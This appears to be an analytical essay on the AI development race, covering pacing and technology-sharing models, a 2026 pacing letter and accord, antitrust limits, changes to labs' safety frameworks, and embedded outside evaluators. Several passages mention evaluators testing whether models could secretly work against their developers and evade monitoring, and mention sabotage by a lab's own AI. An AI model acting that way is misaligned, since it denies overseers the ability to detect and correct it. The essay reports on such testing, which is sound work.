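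In the pacing equilibrium, when two firms are level and exactly at the safety limit, they advance at the same pace as safety. If they are slightly past the limit, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far past it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. When one firm is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader eventually slows down or pauses to let it catch up, unless safety is so far behind that the leader prefers to race forever.

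By giving up its lead, the leader can bring about a future in which neither firm has to race. In the model, only the most advanced system can cause a disaster, so the follower's progress adds no danger. That assumption is questionable if the follower publishes an AI system that criminals can misuse, even if it is weaker than the leader's.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's capability only after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit, which is higher when a race would be more dangerous. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the limit is seven times as high at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

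Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. But their model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder pacing would be with more. With five firms, a leader might have to wait for several followers to catch up, and any one of them could restart the race.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

A leader could instead share technology with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines such a bargain between two states. The laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one earlier discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

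Both sides can gain if the laggard stops testing new systems and the leader shares useful technology with it. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets the technology without paying for research. Accidents also become less frequent because only one side is testing new systems.

In some cases the deal works only if the gap between the developers is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it could still win. When it is two discoveries behind, both sides accept the deal. When it is three behind, the leader refuses because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat. Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses whatever the gap, because losing a race would no longer hurt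 it enough to make the deal worthwhile.

Paying a laggard not to race can fail in cases where sharing technology with it would work. Under a cash deal, the leader's advantage keeps growing until it is far enough ahead to stop paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing before that point, so the leader, expecting that, stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement collapses. Sharing technology prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking the agreement.

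Stafford and Trager compare this bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed states help other countries with civilian nuclear power if those countries give up nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though about 40 could develop them. But some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which shows a danger of sharing.

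An agreement of this kind would reduce the number of frontier developers, since the laggard would stop trying to reach the frontier. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, both firms stay at the frontier. A smaller number of developers could therefore be a result of successful cooperation rather than its cause, and cooperation might also succeed without changing the number.

### The attempt to slow down in 2026

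On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the letter had 1,386 by mid-September. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

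The letter did not call for a pause. The signers reasoned that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a company statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but wrote of a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

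Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), where he wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He described pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

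Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model. His position was consistent with companies slowing down on their own, but not with a common rule. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) mentions opposition from President Trump, whose government didn't want to lose its lead over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

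On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies may train or release models. Auditors could make it easier to detect a company secretly speeding up, but speeding up would not break the Accord.

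In two months, a small group of rivals agreed publicly that they should slow down, but did not agree on how fast to go. This is weak support for the view that having fewer developers makes agreement easier. The companies may have reached a statement quickly because there were few of them, or because it required little of them.

### Who stayed outside

Chinese developers did not sign the Accord, nor did Mistral. Of the seven developers with scores on v5 of the Intelligence Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, while Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not. Moonshot AI had come close to the lead as recently as July.

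China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of Amodei's views, reports that he estimates American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept theirs, a lead of that size would last 12 to 24 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on learning from American models, since there would be less to learn from.

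Open-weight developers disagree with Anthropic about whether laggards should be able to learn in this way. In July, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed an industry letter in support of open-weight models. In its response, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning such models, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Amodei also supports export controls on chips. These policies would keep laggards further behind, so a leader can't easily combine them with Stafford and Trager's bargain, which would give the same laggards a reason to stop racing.

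### What antitrust law allows

Competition law discourages the agreements that might be most effective. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit output, courts usually find the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits, and they could treat a joint promise to train fewer or weaker models the same way. A safety motive might not make the promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

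Antitrust law allows each developer to slow down on its own. Rivals may lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and they can usually adopt common safety standards if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. Congress could exempt a slowdown from antitrust law or impose one itself. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

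It is hard to judge whether developers that ask for a legislated slowdown are sincere. A developer that wants a joint slowdown has good legal reasons to ask for legislation instead of negotiating with its rivals, but one that only wants to look responsible can make the same request, knowing that Congress is unlikely to act soon.

A few firms can restrict output more easily than many can, which is why antitrust authorities worry about small numbers of firms and advocates of pacing welcome them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, describing Amodei's plan for legislation as "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier companies, which would protect most start-ups but could still discourage them from trying to reach the frontier. A law meant to help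 developers slow down might therefore also reduce the number of frontier developers.

### Since October 2026

By the end of November there was still no new law or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also released new models. On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called for legislation but again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the rules to be mandatory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposed no specific thresholds.

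Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded the same day with a different proposal, under which developers would share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. All three companies wanted a common rule, but they had not agreed on which one.

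Anthropic also slowed down on its own, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by then. The slowdown is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could better afford to wait.

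Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much competition limits unilateral restraint. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested measure, but one would also expect it from a company that fears losing ground to its rivals.

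Google's rapid releases in November are consistent with a voluntary slowdown either working or failing. Anthropic had the highest score on the Intelligence Index when it announced its delay, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a follower races until it catches up, even when both firms will later pace. A better test will come if Google or OpenAI catches up while Anthropic is still holding back, because a rival that intends to pace should then slow down too.

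## Whether safety-focused developers raise the standards of their rivals

A careful developer might make its rivals more careful even without an agreement between them. This is the main argument for wanting a larger safety share (S), and it relies on three mechanisms. A safety-focused developer that is ahead can use its lead for safety work. Rivals may copy its policies to avoid looking reckless, which Anthropic's leaders call a "race to the top". Customers and regulators may come to expect its practices from every developer, even those that would never have chosen them.

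The spread of frontier safety frameworks is the best-documented test of whether rivals copy, because the companies published dated versions that anyone can compare.

### How safety policies spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models improved faster than it could add the necessary safeguards, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

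OpenAI followed three months later, in December 2023, with its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2025), which also tied stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, or keep developing one that scored "critical". It added a public scorecard, a search for "unknown unknowns" and a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out on 17 May 2024 and used similar thresholds, but the company called it exploratory and did not plan to implement it fully until early 2025.

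Four days later, the sixteen companies that signed up at the Seoul summit gave themselves until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the Seoul summit, and the other nine did so afterwards, most of them in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

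With only Anthropic's example to follow, two companies adopted safety frameworks in eight months. A public promise with a deadline then brought in nine more in about a year. But governments could ask for something specific because frameworks already existed, so Anthropic may deserve some credit for the later adopters too.

Some of this would probably have happened without Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already promoting the idea of responsible scaling policies and contributed to Anthropic's version. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and responsible scaling was on its list of topics. OpenAI therefore had reasons to publish something that autumn regardless of what Anthropic did. Anthropic's example more plausibly affected the timing and format, and made it harder for rivals to call such a policy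 impractical.

### How the policies weakened

The companies' policies also came to allow similar exceptions to their commitments. The table lists the conditions under which three developers said their safeguards might depend on what rivals did.

| Date | Developer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
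| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic has no significant lead, and it lacks strong evidence that its rivals are safe |

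The developers may have copied these clauses from one another or written them separately in response to the same competition. Anthropic's broader clause came six months before OpenAI's, so Anthropic did not keep its commitments fixed while its rivals weakened theirs.

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning behind the clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. Critics reply that OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met all these conditions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, also noted that the new version dropped a requirement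 to test fine-tuned models and that OpenAI had left this off its list of changes.

OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for some dangers than for others. If anyone can use a rival's model to help make a biological weapon, criminals will mostly respond to safeguards on OpenAI's model by using the rival's instead. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own AI, each developer's precautions reduce the risk from its systems, whatever its rivals do.

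Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports the same argument from an executive, who said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

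Anthropic also dropped the pledge because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with nonbinding public safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that rivals create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

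Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would not, in their view, have that effect. They also thought that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, and had lobbied for regulation less than it should have, given its own argument that only collective action would work.

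On reflection, they preferred the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they considered an honest weaker commitment better than a strong one that the company would abandon when it mattered. This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it implies that the original pledge, the part of the policy that would have required the greatest sacrifice from Anthropic, was never very credible. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul.

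The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it started with strict safeguards and needed evidence of a careless rival before it could relax them. Now it starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every relevant competitor is safe. That evidence is difficult to get when there are many competitors. If Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of getting it for each rival, it would have a 25% chance of getting it for both rivals if there were two, and about a 3% chance of getting it for all of them if there were five.

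Version 3.0 keeps some commitments regardless of what rivals do, including Anthropic's existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. On sabotage by its own AI systems, Anthropic promises mainly to report on the systems' abilities and how it monitors them, though it expects to meet the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry. The collective action argument implies roughly the reverse, since rivals' carelessness undermines protections against misuse more than protections against sabotage. A likely explanation is that Anthropic had already built its protections against misuse and does not yet know how to guarantee protection against sabotage.

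Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But version 3.0 can't have prompted the clauses that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Matching rivals in this way would be a race to the top, though Anthropic did not promise to delay a model until it caught up.

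### Outside evaluators

A more recent test of whether rivals copy safety measures began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard, because it has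 partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* cites people familiar with the talks who said both Anthropic and OpenAI, as late as 5 October, wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

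Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic has therefore largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator. Its other partners have less access, and one, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, needs approval to publish.

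Two METR reports from 5 November show what deep access can achieve, although Anthropic says the project behind them began well before the pledge and is separate from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of its early-warning thresholds. A company reviewing itself would have been less likely to publish that doubt. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

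OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

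This falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told reporters for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

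OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

OpenAI copied Anthropic's pledge within hours but took two months to put a weaker version into practice. It also had other reasons to act. METR staff had already spent several days inside OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI presents the new programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic's pledge probably led critics to judge OpenAI by the standard of "employee-like access", but that is a smaller effect than causing OpenAI to grant such access.

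Better access alone won't make evaluations reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says that test results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings.

### What regulators and customers demand

A practice is more likely to last if governments require it. Williams and Freund write that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and rules under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is now the document it must publish under California's law. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, but these laws also cover large developers that made no promises in Seoul.

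However, the laws preserved the form of the early policies better than their toughest promise, which was to pause if safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 doesn't require such a pause. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework and explain any major change within 30 days, so a company can lower its own standards as long as it gives reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, so it remained free to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy.

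Customers could raise standards without any law, because unsafe AI costs them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers and the developer doesn't. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

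c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost from unsafe behaviour. The agency collects k examples for safety training and the developer collects n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the developer's examples count for less because they are less relevant to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

The developer profits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model. The agencies add to the developer's work until it reaches the level they want. Suppose that level is 10,000 relevant examples and ρ is 0.5. If the developer collects 1 million examples, they are worth 1,000 relevant ones, and each agency adds 9,000. If the developer collects 100 million, the agencies add none.

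Competition makes the agencies more careful than would maximise their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents can take business from the others. With four agencies, β = 1 and services halfway between unrelated and identical, each aims for 41% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it bears the whole cost of its safety work but has to bargain with its customers over the benefits. If it charges by subscription and gets half of those benefits, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies are still adding data of their own. Its underinvestment then makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it, because the agencies make up the difference.

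This is encouraging about ordinary accidents, but it does little to support raising S, because the developer in Tsoy's model invests in safety even though it cares only about profit. The model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether customers learn from a careful developer to demand the same care from a careless one. In practice, customers can also punish caution, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to let it use Claude without restrictions.

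Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, where the incentive would be far weaker because most of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the developer. If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, a safeguard that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the world. A customer that would itself lose $100 million in the catastrophe should pay no more than $100,000 for the safeguard, so even 1,000 such customers would together pay only 1% of its value.

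### How long a lead must last

A careful developer can still use its lead to make AI development safer, even if rivals don't copy it and customers don't pay for its caution. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that a safety-conscious company with a clear lead could move cautiously, whereas several leading companies might race, even if they only believed they were in a race. AI Impacts would prefer that the leader not control its suppliers, so that a chip maker or data company could slow the leader down if it proved careless.

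A lead gives a developer a fixed amount of extra time. A developer that is seven weeks ahead can stop for seven weeks or work at half speed for fourteen before its rivals catch up. The lead is useful only if the extra safety work fits into that time. Seven weeks has been the median lead in public test scores since early 2024, and the table compares it with some safety measures from 2026.

| Safety measure | Time | Fits into seven weeks? |
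|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before it uses a new model for capability research | 14 days | Yes |
| Outside review of a Risk Report under version 3.0 | 30 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay to the training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Barely |
| The wait that Amodei wants the law to require | 60 to 90 days | No |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months | No |
| The extra time that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years | No |

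Some of this work can happen during development, so not all of it uses up the lead. An evaluator can spend four months inside a company without delaying anything. But if the evaluator finds a serious problem, fixing it may take longer than the lead lasts.

Anthropic's delay shows how little time a single developer has to spare. In November its best model was three points ahead of OpenAI's on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI was improving fast enough that autumn to gain three points in six to seven weeks, so a six-week delay would use up nearly the whole lead. The American companies could delay longer if they slowed down together, because they could draw on their lead over Chinese developers. Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, which is less than the year or two he hopes for.

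In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises that if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. For now, the policy defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", a term the policy doesn't define.

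Anthropic may be close to that kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its latest policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But the promise would probably not oblige Anthropic to wait, because OpenAI and Google are only weeks behind, and Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

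Faster research could shorten or lengthen a developer's lead. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If its rivals also double their speed, they can close a seven-week gap in three and a half weeks. If only the leader speeds up, it gains a week on them every week and could be a year ahead within a year. It could then slow down for as long as Amodei thinks necessary without falling behind. But it would first have to race at double speed for a year, and during that time its rivals would have little reason to believe that it planned to stop.

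## Whether safety-focused developers add to the race

The two halves of the indicator conflict only when a safety-focused developer enters the market. If one of five frontier developers is safety-focused and a second safety-focused one enters, the number of developers (N) rises from five to six, which looks worse, while the safety-focused share (S) rises from 20% to 33%, which looks better.

| What happens to the original five | N | S |
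|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20% |
| A safety-focused developer enters | 6 | 33% |
| It enters by hiring away the safety-minded staff of the existing safety-focused developer, which then stops qualifying | 6 | 17% |
| A careless developer becomes safety-focused | 5 | 40% |

Each additional safety-focused developer also adds less to S than the one before. If there are already four careless developers, the first safety-focused one adds 13 points to S, the second about 10 and the third 7, while each adds one to N. Someone who thinks an extra developer does as much harm as a ten-point rise in S does good would welcome the first, be roughly indifferent to the second and oppose the third.

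### Five decisions, 2010 to 2024

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Legg said the next year he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The founders met an early backer, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also invested and joined the board. He explained his strategy in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care."

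In April 2026, Tallinn said on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast that Hassabis had hoped DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. In Tallinn's view, this plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas moved between the companies and kept any one of them from getting far ahead.

OpenAI's founders started it in December 2015, partly to keep Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, from winning the race to AGI. Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that May that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. OpenAI began as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Tallinn offered to fund its safety research but never put money into it. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop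 competing with that project and start helping it, which would have lowered N. A year later it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT.

Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". He sued OpenAI over its shift toward profit, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

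Open Philanthropy tried to make an existing developer safer instead of creating a new one. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance than for the work the money would pay for. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The grant was 3% of what donors had pledged to OpenAI but nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million they eventually gave.

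Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The safety field had gained a real vote at OpenAI, but that vote had little effect once investors and employees opposed it.

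The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too little about safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, joined it. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Tallinn did not expect the company to make money. He thought it was great to have a safety-focused developer, but he had doubts from the start. He told Semafor that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could speed up development. He wanted someone he trusted on the board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

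By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building frontier AI systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them. Anthropic has since moved to the front of the race. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk admitted he had been wrong about the company and that no rival had released a model as good as its best. Four months later Anthropic sold shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it, and *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics think the share sale will test its commitment to safety.

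Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders said that having a single product, safe superintelligence, would protect the company's work from short-term commercial pressure. Its early money came from ordinary venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, which was then campaigning against California's AI safety bill. Sutskever at first planned to release nothing until the company reached its goal, but in November 2025 he said he now put more weight on letting people see powerful AI in stages. The company had no public model then, so it did not yet add to N under any definition based on test scores.

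The three later companies all began with people who didn't trust an existing developer. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had left OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023 for similar reasons. People who worry about AI but can't agree on whom to trust with it may therefore keep increasing the number of developers, even if each of them would prefer fewer.

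### New money and people

A new developer can speed up AI by bringing in money and researchers that the industry would not otherwise have had. Tallinn replies that he only displaced other investors. He has since written that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start if he had not invested. Safe Superintelligence's fundraising supports his claim, since the company raised $1 billion within three months without help from the safety field. But that was after ChatGPT's release, when investors were far keener on AI than they had been in early 2021.

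Even if Tallinn is right that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, the investors he displaced still had their money. If they put half of it into other AI companies, every $100 million from a safety-minded investor adds $50 million to the industry as a whole. The displacement argument holds fully only if those investors put none of the money into AI.

The usual reply to concerns about talent is that the researchers would have built AI elsewhere. This is almost certainly true of Anthropic's founders, who were already doing so at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had advanced the language models there that led to ChatGPT, and the founders' departure probably slowed OpenAI at first. But the reply doesn't account for the people they later recruited from universities and safety organisations, or for the effect of splitting one team into two rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,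 dividing the same resources among more firms is enough to make a race faster and more dangerous.

Some critics go back further and blame the field for the whole approach of training ever larger language models. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares its members to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first tried to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret and urged the United States to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was building one. henryaj argues that the AI researchers didn't try secrecy first, at a time when it wasn't obvious that anybody else wanted to spend millions of dollars training language models.

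The charge that safety-minded researchers caused the race probably goes too far. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017, and Google was training its own models before ChatGPT came out. But Google was in less of a hurry to release them, so the charge that safety-minded researchers made the race start sooner is easier to defend.

### Provoking rivals

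A developer can also speed up its rivals just by existing. In 2023 The Atlantic reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and helped hasten the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic did have a chatbot by then. According to Tallinn, it could have released Claude much earlier than it did but waited to address safety concerns. If The Atlantic's account is right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI even while holding back its own product.

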